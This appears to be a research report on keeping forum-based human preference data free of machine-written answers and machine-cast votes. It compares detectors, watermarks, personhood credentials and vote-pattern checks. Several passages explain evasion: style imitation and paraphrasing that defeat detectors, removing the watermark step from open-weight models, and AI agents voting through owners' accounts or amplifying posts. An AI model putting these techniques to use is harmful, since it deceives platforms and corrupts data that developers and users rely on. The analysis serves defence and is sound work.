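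These results are less favourable to machine votes than they look. Afzali and colleagues' small models had first learned from human labels. The scores also measure how often a separate reward model, Skywork's in most tests, preferred the trained model's answers, and no people judged them. If human and machine preferences differ, a test like this could easily favour the machine's.

Skywork's own experiments suggest that people and AI work best together. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checking raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what to look for in each pair, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The annotators still had to make the final decision. These results are encouraging for AI-assisted votes, at least from voters who take as much care.

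All of these teams knew which labels came from machines. Afzali and colleagues could weight each label by the model's confidence, and Liu and colleagues could check machine labels against a separate set that people had verified. A machine vote on a forum has no record of the model, its instructions or its confidence. When such votes are recorded as human, it becomes harder to find the preferences that people can't easily write down.

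Machine votes also make the data an unreliable test of AI judges. Suppose a judge agrees with human voters 70 percent of the time and always agrees with votes cast by the model it runs on. If that model casts a fifth of the votes, the judge will appear to agree with people 76 percent of the time. The judge has partly been tested against itself, but a developer might take the higher score as evidence that it is good enough to replace human voters.

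## Can machine text and machine votes be filtered out?

A developer who wants only human-written answers could run a detector over a forum's text and drop whatever it flags. Detectors now work well on long passages but are much less reliable on short Reddit comments, which are the answers in a Reddit preference pair. Votes are harder to filter than text, and an outside developer can't filter them at all.

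### How predictable are the words?

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, usually one of the more likely ones. People choose words for their meaning, so they use unlikely words more often.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, turned this difference into a score. Their detector runs a language model over the text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually appear. It then works out what the total would have been if the model had picked each word at random according to its own probabilities. The score is the difference between the two, measured in standard deviations:

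score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the total for the actual text, μ is the average total for the random picks, and σ is their standard deviation. If the text's total is −200 and the random picks average −230 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written passages typically scored about 3 and human ones about 0. In 2023 the detector caught 80 percent of ChatGPT's text and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human text.

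But how predictable an answer is depends on the question, which the detector doesn't see. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a chatbot asked to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable given the request but very surprising without it, so the answer looks human to the detector.

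Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related language models:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The log-perplexity measures how surprising the text's words are to one model, on average. The log cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to the other. An odd topic raises both numbers, so it has little effect on the ratio. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

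### Why Reddit comments are harder

Ibrahim and Zaki found that both detectors did worse on Reddit comments than on posts. The table gives the AUROC for text from each of the four language models they prompted to sound like ordinary Reddit users.

| Model that wrote the text | Fast-DetectGPT, posts | Fast-DetectGPT, comments | Binoculars, posts | Binoculars, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.966 | 0.794 | 0.967 | 0.939 |
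| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.916 | 0.664 | 0.963 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.889 | 0.585 | 0.935 | 0.768 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.875 | 0.552 | 0.896 | 0.698 |

Comments by GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models, had an average Fast-DetectGPT score of −0.04, compared with −0.24 for human comments. Their average Binoculars score was 0.936, which is on the human side of that detector's usual threshold.

The comments were shorter than the posts, at 120 to 300 words instead of 250 to 450, so the detectors had less text to analyze. They also weren't given the post that each comment answered. This is the capybara problem again, and it may be why Binoculars, which partly corrects for it, did better.

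Ibrahim and Zaki also report the average and spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, these allow a rough calculation of how much a filter would catch, which an AUROC doesn't show directly. A Fast-DetectGPT threshold that flags 5 percent of human comments would catch about 26 percent of GPT-4o's comments, 9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's, 8 percent of DeepSeek-V3's and 5 percent of GLM-5.2's, so for GLM-5.2 it would do no better than deleting comments at random. A threshold with the same false-positive rate on posts would catch about 81 percent of GPT-4o's posts.

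Most Reddit comments are too short to test for machine text. Ibrahim and Zaki left out comments under 200 characters because Fast-DetectGPT can't score them reliably. In 2024–25, only 44 percent of comments in informational communities and 27 percent in hobby communities were long enough. If comments were paired at random, both would be long enough in about 19 percent of informational pairs and 7 percent of hobby pairs. A developer would therefore have to discard most pairs or keep them at least partly unchecked. Fewer pairs might be affected in practice, since comments with enough votes for a dataset may be longer than average.

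### Learning from examples

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to distinguish human text from machine text. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they built the classifier that their company, Pangram, sells. They look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written, have a language model write a similar text for each, and train the classifier on both. This lowers the false-positive rate by teaching the classifier to separate the hardest cases.

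Detectors work very well on long texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 percent of fully machine-written documents and flagged no human-written ones. In the same study, leading chatbots that were simply asked how much of each document AI had written rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on passages of about 500 words. Neither flagged any of the 495 human passages, and they missed at most 1 percent of the passages that AI had written from a simple prompt.

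A free detector may do much worse than a commercial one. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old web pages as machine-written. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8 percent.

The evidence on short texts is mixed. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram made almost no errors even on passages of 50 words or fewer. Yet the company sets a minimum of 50 words. Its engineer Elyas Masrour explains that the classifier needs context, because a few words around "delve", a chatbot favourite, aren't enough to tell who wrote them. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector for scientific text, found that Pangram 4's detection rate depended heavily on length. The two studies tested different versions of Pangram on different kinds of text, so both results could be right, but neither shows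 how well it works on Reddit comments. In the slightly more relevant *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 machine-written texts, which included Reddit posts but no comments.

The most relevant test of short replies is in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). Language models imitated real users of Reddit and the messaging service Telegram. The models received a description of the user, sometimes with examples of past messages, and had to match the length of the user's real messages. The machine-written messages averaged 136 characters, so most would have been too short for Ibrahim and Zaki's test.

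Statistical detectors did poorly on these messages, with an AUROC of 0.68 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars. A classifier trained on messages of the same kind reached 0.97, and 0.92 on those of up to 50 characters. But its AUROC fell to 0.71 on tweets from real AI-powered bots, which it had not seen in training. Those tweets should have been fairly easy to detect, because they came from bots that had given themselves away.

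The detector that Sun and colleagues had used to measure machine-written text on Reddit scored 0.999 on its own benchmark but 0.62 on the tweets, an even larger drop. A high score on a detector's own benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a forum. La Cava and colleagues chose a statistical detector for Reddit partly because classifiers trained on news or essays do worse on conversation, and because they knew of no large labelled set of Reddit comments to train on.

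Detection is much more accurate when it judges accounts instead of single messages. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the messages from each account, the AUROC of one of their classifiers on the real bots rose from 0.72 to 0.99. Twenty messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. A developer who knows which account posted each message could do the same, but averaging would work less well for people who only occasionally paste in a chatbot's answer.

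### Using the question

Stack Exchange is a better place to use detectors because its answers tend to be longer and each comes with a detailed question. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses the question. ChatGPT first writes a reference answer, and a neural network then flags the posted answer if it is similar enough to the reference. During training, the network learned to place ChatGPT's answers near the reference and human answers far from it.

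In the main test, SOGPTSpotter caught 580 of 600 ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8 of 600 human answers, a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of machine answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 98 to 94 on Mathematics Stack Exchange and to between 91 and 93 on answers by other companies' models. Many of its errors came from short answers and answers that were mostly code.

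Ma and colleagues also ran the detector on 50,000 real Stack Overflow answers posted between November 2022 and April 2024. It flagged 146 as AI-written. They submitted edits to 50 of these, replacing each answer with a warning that AI had written it. Reviewers accepted 47 of the edits, and the site deleted those answers.

This suggests that most of the flags were right, although the reviewers knew from the warning what to expect. It doesn't show how many machine-written answers the detector missed. With a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent, the detector should have flagged roughly 650 human answers, more than four times its total number of flags. Something about ordinary answers clearly made it flag fewer of them, and it may have caught fewer machine-written ones for the same reason. The human answers in the test were unusual, since they all came from experienced users and had more than five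 upvotes.

### Disguised, edited and non-native writing

People can make machine text harder to detect without much effort. When Epoch AI showed a language model five passages by an author and asked it to write in the same style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the results, up from at most 1 percent. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter. Paraphrasing also helps. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it lowered GPTZero's F1 score from 79 to 73, but SOGPTSpotter's only from 98 to 96, probably because a paraphrased answer still resembles the reference.

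Many texts have both a human and a machine author. *SnapJudge* reports that, on one set of human texts edited by AI, the detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 2.5 percent and 0.9 percent, while EditLens, a classifier designed for edited text, caught 59 percent. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests that edited text is hard to detect because it lacks the consistent style of fully machine-written text. Some words are still signs of AI editing, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often in edited text as in human text.

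Some detectors return a verdict of "mixed" for text that seems part human and part AI. Counting this text as machine-written would be a mistake for most preference datasets. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found that false positives rose sharply when "mixed" counted as AI use. There is also little reason to remove someone's own advice just because they used a chatbot to tidy it up.

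False positives can also fall mainly on certain groups. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent of essays by non-native English speakers. Current detectors may be much better, and Pangram (2026) reports that its May 2026 model makes fewer such mistakes. A developer should still check, because Reddit's users already come disproportionately from English-speaking countries, and a biased filter would make the dataset even less representative. In other languages, the detector may instead miss machine text. Binoculars caught only about 15 percent of non-English machine text in tests by Visokay and colleagues.

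### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 100,000 answers, of which language models wrote 5 percent. Write s for that share, d for the share of machine-written answers the detector catches, and f for its false-positive rate. After the developer deletes everything the detector flags, the machine-written share of what remains is:

remaining share = s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

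The table compares two detectors with invented rates. The poor detector performs much like Fast-DetectGPT does on comments by Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3. Even the good one is considerably worse than Pangram is on long documents.

| | No filter | Good detector (d = 80%, f = 2%) | Poor detector (d = 10%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written answers removed | 0 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Human answers removed | 0 | 1,900 | 4,750 |
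| Answers left | 100,000 | 94,100 | 94,750 |
| Machine-written share of answers left | 5% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Random pairs with at least one machine-written answer | 9.8% | 2.1% | 9.3% |

Both detectors delete between 5,000 and 6,000 answers, but nine in ten of those the poor detector deletes are human-written. A developer who used it would lose almost 5,000 good answers and still have nearly the same proportion of machine-written ones. They could easily miss this if they looked only at the size of the filtered dataset.

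The good detector is worth using, although the machine-written answers it misses will tend to be the ones that look most human. This may limit the damage, since a reward model can't easily learn to favour a chatbot's style from answers that don't show it. But those answers can still contain invented personal experience.

### Signs of a fake vote

A forum has to judge a vote by the account that cast it and that account's history. Trokhymovych and colleagues list clues that researchers have long used to find automated accounts, such as very frequent or regular activity and unusual connections to other accounts. The same clues can apply to votes. An account that is one day old, has never commented and upvotes an answer seconds after it appears is more suspicious than one with years of varied activity. None of these signs is proof, because genuine users also open new accounts and a patient attacker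 can let fake ones age.

Accounts that repeatedly vote together are often a stronger clue. Suppose two people each vote on 100 of a forum's 10,000 comments, chosen at random. On average, they will have one comment in common (100 × 100 / 10,000). If two accounts have 60 in common, chance can't explain the overlap. The accounts may still belong to two honest people who read the same threads, so the forum needs to compare them with other readers of those threads. An attacker can avoid the pattern by using different accounts for each target, but then needs many more accounts.

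These checks would probably miss an AI agent that votes through its owner's account. A forum could ask popular language models to judge the same answers and see whether an account agrees with one of them unusually often. But some people will prefer the same answers as a model, and it would take a lot of votes to tell them apart from agents.

Outside developers see only vote totals, so they can't run any of these checks and have to rely on the forum to revoke fake votes.

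### Defences from Chatbot Arena

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a more exact version of the check on voting patterns. The site first uses past votes to estimate how likely ordinary users are to make each choice. For each new user, it multiplies the probabilities of all their choices to get L, the likelihood of the whole record, and calculates:

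T = −2 ln L

T is higher when the user's choices are less typical. The site then simulates many ordinary users who cast the same number of votes, and flags the real user if fewer than 1 percent of the simulated users have a T at least as high. By design, this also flags about 1 percent of honest users.

The researchers proposed adding random noise to the ranking before publishing it, to catch attackers who evade the test by copying the public ranking. An attacker who copies the altered ranking will vote slightly differently from real users, and the site, which has the true ranking, can look for that difference. More noise makes attackers easier to catch but the published ranking less accurate.

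Adding noise to a forum's vote totals would do preference data more harm than good, because developers use those totals to build pairs. When two answers are one vote apart, a small change could reverse the label. The test would also be harder to use on a forum. Chatbot Arena has thousands of votes on each popular chatbot, enough to show how people usually judge it. Most forum answers have only a few votes, too few to establish what a typical voter would choose.

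The researchers' other proposals make cheating more expensive. They break down the cost of an attack like this:

total cost = number of accounts needed × cost per account + number of actions × cost per action + cost of recognizing the chatbots

Requiring a phone number or an established social media account raises an attacker's cost per account. Limiting how often each account can vote raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, raises the cost per vote because the attacker has to pay a service to solve it.

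Forums already normally limit each account to one vote per answer, so 30 fake votes on one answer require 30 accounts. Yet Reddit upvotes sell for only about two cents each. A stricter check on new accounts would probably raise that price. A puzzle before every vote would too, but many honest readers wouldn't bother to solve one just to upvote a helpful answer.

### A whole dataset or a single pair

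A filter can improve a large dataset even if its judgment of any single answer is unreliable. In the example, the good detector reduces the share of pairs with a machine-written answer from 9.8 to 2.1 percent. The remaining machine-written answers would probably do little harm to a reward model trained on the data.

But even that detector can't establish who wrote a given answer. People wrote about a third of the answers it flags (1,900 of 5,900). If only 2 percent of answers were machine-written, the share estimated for Reddit replies in 2026, people would have written more than half of the flagged answers. Passing the filter is better evidence, since only about 0.4 percent of the remaining answers would be machine-written at that share, but it doesn't show whether people cast the votes.

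This matters most for small test sets, such as the 2,480 pairs that Fein and colleagues used to compare AI judges with readers. A developer building a new test set could filter the text and then pay people to check the votes. At Skywork's rates, one paid judgement on each of 2,480 pairs would cost about $250 to $1,740 in total. Doing the same for millions of training pairs would remove the benefit of using free votes.

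## Can posts and votes carry proof of where they came from?

Detectors can only estimate who wrote a text by looking at its wording. Provenance could make that guesswork unnecessary by attaching evidence to a post, vote or account of who or what produced it. Ideally, a developer collecting preference data would know that people hold the accounts, wrote the answers and made the judgements behind the votes. Each of these needs a different kind of proof, and a forum can have one without the others.

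### Is there a person behind the account?

In a March 2026 post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", Reddit's Steve Huffman announced an [App] label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, along with human checks for some other accounts, according to PPC Land. The label used to appear only on content from apps, but since 31 March it has also appeared on account profiles, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains. Dataset builders can easily leave out labelled accounts.

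The checks apply only to accounts that look suspicious, for example because they write or post unusually fast, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit would need other clues to notice an account that only votes. The account's owner can pass with a passkey or a biometric service such as Face ID or World ID, and Reddit restricts accounts that fail, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Reddit may also have to ask for government ID in places with age-verification laws, such as the UK and Australia, though Slashdot notes that the company would rather not. Huffman wants to confirm that a person is behind the account without learning who.

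A passkey is a cryptographic key that works only after someone unlocks a device with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Using one is decent evidence that a person was present at the time. But one person can make passkeys for many accounts, and can hand an account to a program after passing the check.

It is hard to tell how well the policy works. The July results in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Chen and Hutchinson, 2026) concern spam and revoked votes, which also depend on Reddit's other defences. In November, Novaknown found that Reddit still checked only accounts it already suspected. Novaknown also estimated that enough upvotes to get a planted post quoted by chatbots cost about 40 cents. That price suggests accounts for hire are still plentiful, but without a price from before March we can't tell whether the checks made any difference.

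Reddit also has a commercial reason not to check everyone. According to Novaknown, advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the latest quarter, while Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for Reddit's posts. If checking everyone drove away even a small share of readers, Reddit could lose more in advertising than it gained from selling cleaner data.

### One person, one account

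Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a stronger check. They point out that phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys are too easy to collect to show that two accounts belong to different people. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once. It has two stages:

- **Enrolment.** The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check includes something offline, such as an appearance in person or a physical document, because AI can't easily fake that. The person's device then holds a secret key.
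- **Use.** When a forum asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

To prevent repeat sign-ups, the device can also compute a pseudonym for each site:

pseudonym = F(secret key, site name)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can work out the key from the pseudonym. A key always produces the same pseudonym on Reddit, so Reddit would notice a second sign-up. The key produces a different pseudonym on Quora, and the two sites can't link them, even with the issuer's help.

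World ID, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to found, follows a similar plan. For its strongest form of verification, a device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. The system rejects anyone whose code closely matches an existing one. A site can then limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name.

Adler and colleagues want several credential issuers, because a single one would hold too much data and power. But having several loosens the limit on accounts. If a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can have three accounts. Casting 30 fake votes on an answer would then require at least ten people, whereas at present one person with 30 accounts could cast them all.

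The proposal has serious drawbacks, which Adler and colleagues discuss. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on such documents would exclude them at first. People may also speak less freely if they fear that someone could link their posts to their identity, even if this is mathematically impossible. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and readers might then dismiss the dissidents' posts as fake. Some governments have restricted World ID's data collection, claiming that it broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions.

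Exclusion would also affect preference data, because Reddit's voters are already unrepresentative and counting only votes from people with credentials could narrow the group further.

Rented identities are the most direct threat to votes. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open many accounts. People would verify many accounts and hand them to AIs, much as bot operators now pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. They recommend limiting the number of accounts per credential and making people prove regularly that they still hold it. This should raise the price of a fake vote, since someone who rents out their only account risks losing it, but a buyer willing to pay that price could still get one.

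Credentials also would not stop a person from letting an AI agent vote through their own verified account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site would struggle to detect this, and suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours. They also propose that people use their credentials to vouch openly for their agents. A forum could then count the agents' votes separately, which would suit developers well, but this would work only if owners declared their agents.

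### Did a person write the text?

No common technology marks text as human-written. A forum could record people as they type, but anyone could retype a chatbot's answer. AI companies have instead begun to mark what their models write.

The leading method is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the principle behind the company's own version. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, and a random number normally decides between them. The watermark replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key. In its simplest form, SynthID-Text works like this:

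1. A function takes the key and the last few words, and assigns each possible next word a 0 or a 1 that looks random.
2. The program draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities.
3. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. If they tie, the program picks one at random.

The full method draws more candidates and holds a knockout tournament, with new 0s and 1s in each round.

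Suppose the model is equally likely to continue "The weather today was cold and" with "overcast" or "grey". Half the time, both draws produce the same word, which has a 1 in half of those cases. When the draws differ, the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, so it has a 1 in three-quarters of those cases. Overall, the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent in text from any other source. Anyone with the key can recompute the 0s and 1s and count them.

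The evidence therefore builds up with length. If n is the number of words and c is the share of them that involved an even choice between two candidates, the watermarked text's average score is:

standard deviations above chance = c√n / 4

With such a choice at every word, a 400-word text scores 5, which almost never happens by chance. A 25-word text scores only 1.25, and about one human text in ten would score that high. If only half the words involve a choice, the text must be four times as long to score the same. The real method gets more information from each word because it uses several rounds, but the watermark is still hard to detect in short texts and texts with few choices. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Code also leaves few choices, which limits how useful watermarks can be on Stack Overflow.

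An advantage of watermarks over detectors is that false positives shouldn't fall mainly on non-native speakers or people who write predictably, because human text gets roughly random 0s and 1s whatever its style. The watermark also shouldn't affect votes much. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference.

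### What a missing watermark means

A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A step in the program that picks the words adds the watermark, so people who download an open-weight model can remove that step. DeepSeek-V3 is one such model, and Fast-DetectGPT was already nearly useless at detecting its comments. With other models, light editing usually leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it.

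A detected watermark can also mislead. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries one, because Claude chose every word. A developer who deleted all watermarked answers would therefore exclude people who write in their own language and have a chatbot translate, even when their advice comes from their own experience. Proofreading leaves little or no watermark, so most answers that a chatbot only corrected would remain in the data.

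A forum would also need to check each text against every company's key. If ten companies each offered a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, and the errors were independent, nearly 10 percent of human texts would be flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Stricter thresholds would fix that, but the tests would then need longer texts to detect AI writing.

For now, forums may not be able to run the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to regulators, the media, independent researchers, certain other groups, and some companies that must check their own Claude output. A university team building a preference dataset might qualify, but a forum or a rival AI developer doesn't clearly fit any of these groups.

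### The duty to mark

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (Goodwin, 2026) confirms that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That date has also passed, so the duty now covers both groups. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the rules, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

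Many machine-written comments will still carry no usable mark. Information Age reports that the rules exempt "very short text". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, puts the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most Reddit comments in Ibrahim and Zaki's data had fewer than 200 characters, or about 35 words.

Coverage also depends on the company and the country. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, although six older models may not do so reliably if a developer changes the settings that control word choice. OpenAI announced an extension of its watermarking to text on 5 October, but its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the extension as covering text "in the EU". Information Age had expected both companies to apply their watermarks everywhere. If OpenAI's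 wording is exact, a ChatGPT answer that an American pastes into Reddit may carry no watermark.

Text that was in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, as Cobalt (2026) points out. Watermarks therefore can't help with most of the machine-written posts from the first three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

### Banning what moderators can't prove

Forums can also forbid machine-written text. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release, because many of them looked convincing but were wrong. The ban also covers answers that a chatbot has only reworded.

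Enforcing the ban on machine-written answers led to the moderators' strike of 2023. At the end of May, the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing posts and suspending users on most kinds of suspicion, arguing that they accused too many innocent people. Moderators replied that this made the ban almost unenforceable, and many stopped work in June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on which signs of machine writing moderators could act on. The ban survived, and the site's deletion of 47 answers that Ma and colleagues reported shows that it was sometimes enforced. Both sides had a point, since moderators will miss most machine-written answers if they wait for proof but will sometimes punish people who write like a chatbot if they act on style.

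Reddit's sitewide policies don't ban using AI to write posts or comments, so each subreddit makes its own rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6 to 1.2 percent, but most subreddits are tiny and have no published rules at all. Among the largest 1 percent, which matter more for preference data, the share rose from 8.4 to 17.1 percent.

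The team found 4,458 AI rules in a broader sample from November 2024 and used a language model to classify them. About 55 percent were outright bans, and 18 percent required people to disclose that they had used AI. Most of the rules concerned images or art, and only 6.6 percent mentioned text specifically, though a general ban on "AI-generated content" would cover text too. About eight rules, or 0.18 percent, concerned voting.

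A rule against AI content is only weak evidence that people wrote a subreddit's text. Communities usually write rules after something has gone wrong, so a subreddit with a ban may have had more machine-written text than one without. The lack of a rule is also only weak evidence that text is machine-written. Support communities are less likely than others to have AI rules, and Lloyd and colleagues suggest this may be because members already agree about AI and don't need rules.

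Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI. Together, the moderators oversaw more than 100 communities, the largest with over 32 million members. They looked for signs of AI use in the text and in the user's behaviour, a method they knew was unreliable and that took time. Some used detectors, but none trusted one enough to let it remove posts automatically. They were also wary of accusing members unfairly.

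Some of the moderators thought that explaining the rules had kept AI text from becoming a bigger problem than other unwanted posts. That is plausible, since many people will follow a clear rule even if nobody can catch them breaking it. But the interviews date from the summer of 2023, and the moderators could judge only the cases they noticed.

### Did a person make the judgement?

None of these measures reaches the judgement behind a vote:

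| Measure | Does a person hold the account? | Did a person write the text? | Did a person make the judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's human check | Shown at the time of the check, for suspicious accounts only | Not shown | Not shown |
| Personhood credential | Shown, with a limit on accounts per person | Not shown | Not shown |
| Text watermark | Not shown | Not shown, but can reveal that a particular model was involved | Not shown |
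| Forum ban on AI text | Not shown | Not shown, depends on honesty and moderators | Not shown |

A vote can't carry a text watermark because it contains no text. Adler and colleagues describe a group of AI-run accounts that only amplify posts by real people, so the deception lies entirely in the choice of what to promote. Fake upvotes on honest answers pose the same problem.

A forum could require a fingerprint or face scan for each vote. This would stop an agent from voting while its owner is away, but it would show only that a person approved the click. People who sell their votes or copy a chatbot's verdict would still pass. The scan would also probably deter most honest readers from voting.

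### What a platform could supply with its votes

Platforms know far more about each vote than they display, and they could share some of it with the developers who license their data. The most obvious addition is a second total that counts only votes from verified accounts. If software cast 30 of an answer's 55 votes, the verified total would exclude those 30, as long as the accounts it used were unverified.

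Reddit's current checks are a poor basis for a total of verified votes. Reddit checks only suspicious accounts, so the accounts that have passed are ones that once looked like bots, and most ordinary readers have never been checked. A useful total would require many ordinary voters to volunteer for verification, and even then it would be small. If a tenth of voters were verified, an answer with 12 votes would have about one verified vote, too few to compare it with another answer.

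Verified votes might be more useful for measuring bias across a whole topic. Suppose that in threads about mattresses, verified voters prefer independent advice to product recommendations 60 percent of the time, while all voters do so 50 percent of the time. A developer could leave those threads out. If the two groups agree in cooking threads, the developer could keep the unverified cooking votes too. The comparison is imperfect because people who verify may have different tastes from those who don't.

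Vote timestamps would help even without verification. SHP discards every pair in which the earlier answer won, because that answer had a head start. With timestamps, a developer could count only the votes cast after both answers had appeared. In the earlier example, the 9:00 answer finished with 40 votes and the 13:00 answer with 12. If 35 of the first answer's votes came before 13:00, it received only 5 after that, compared with 12 for the later answer, which now looks better. The early answer may still have benefited from a higher place on the page, so timestamps would only reduce the problem. They would also expose bursts, such as 30 votes within a minute.

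A third possibility is to record which votes the platform has revoked, and when. Revoking a fake early upvote doesn't remove the real votes it attracted. With this record, a developer could find the answers that had received fake early upvotes and drop them, or ignore the votes cast while the fake ones were visible.

The most revealing record would list every account's votes under a code name. Developers could then look for accounts that repeatedly vote together, which only the platform can do now. But a list of someone's upvotes can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and may be enough to identify them. It would be safer for the platform to run the check itself and share only a score for each answer.

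Stack Exchange already publishes one of these records, a table of individual votes in its public data dump, separate from the totals that Kim and colleagues found limiting. The table gives the day of each upvote and downvote but not the time of day or the voter. A developer can use it to count the votes each answer had received by the same age, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did at five weeks, but can't tell which of two votes on the same day came first.

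Public Reddit datasets such as SHP report votes only as totals. Paying customers may get more, but licensing contracts are private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any include verified totals or marks for revoked votes. A developer negotiating a licence has good reason to ask for both, since only the platform can provide them.

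## Is it enough to use only older data?

Since neither detectors nor proof of origin can guarantee human data, a developer could use posts and votes from before chatbots were common. The natural cutoff is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Stack Exchange this works well if the developer also excludes newer votes on older answers. But older data can't supply preferences about anything that has appeared since the cutoff. Developers would have to pay people for those preferences, and the people they pay may use AI too.

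### Why the end of November 2022?

A date cutoff doesn't depend on how a text is worded, so it works as well on a six-word comment as on a long essay and doesn't penalize people who write like a chatbot. The forum records the date, so the person posting can't easily fake it. Ibrahim and Zaki relied on such a cutoff when they used Reddit posts and comments from January 2021 to November 2022 as their sample of human writing.

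Older data isn't perfectly human either, because bots and earlier language models posted on forums before ChatGPT, and people were already buying votes. But few people then had a tool that could write a convincing answer to almost any question.

The cutoff excludes only roughly 5 percent of the Stack Overflow archive. People asked about 1.3 million of its 24 million questions between January 2023 and July 2026, based on the yearly counts given earlier. A developer would lose much more data from Reddit, where people kept posting.

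A date cutoff doesn't exclude later edits. Someone can rewrite a 2019 answer with a chatbot in 2025, and the answer keeps its 2019 date. Stack Exchange publishes each post's revision history, so a developer can restore the text as it stood at the cutoff. This would also fix the older problem of people often improving an answer after it becomes popular. Spangher and colleagues found that words such as "edit" and "added" were strongly associated with high votes on Math Stack Exchange. A reward model trained on the final text could learn to favour the word "edit", which many voters never saw.

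### Old answers keep gaining votes

Selecting only older posts does not exclude newer votes. An answer from 2019 can still gain votes in 2026, and software may cast some of them.

Suppose someone asked a programming question in 2016. Answer A appeared the same year and answer B in 2019. On 30 November 2022, A had 48 net votes and B had 41. By July 2026, A had gained 4 more and B had gained 16, so B led by 57 to 52. The three rules for making pairs treat these totals as follows, if the asker accepted neither answer:

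| Rule | Votes up to 30 November 2022 | Votes up to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes | A preferred, 48 to 41 | B preferred, 57 to 52 |
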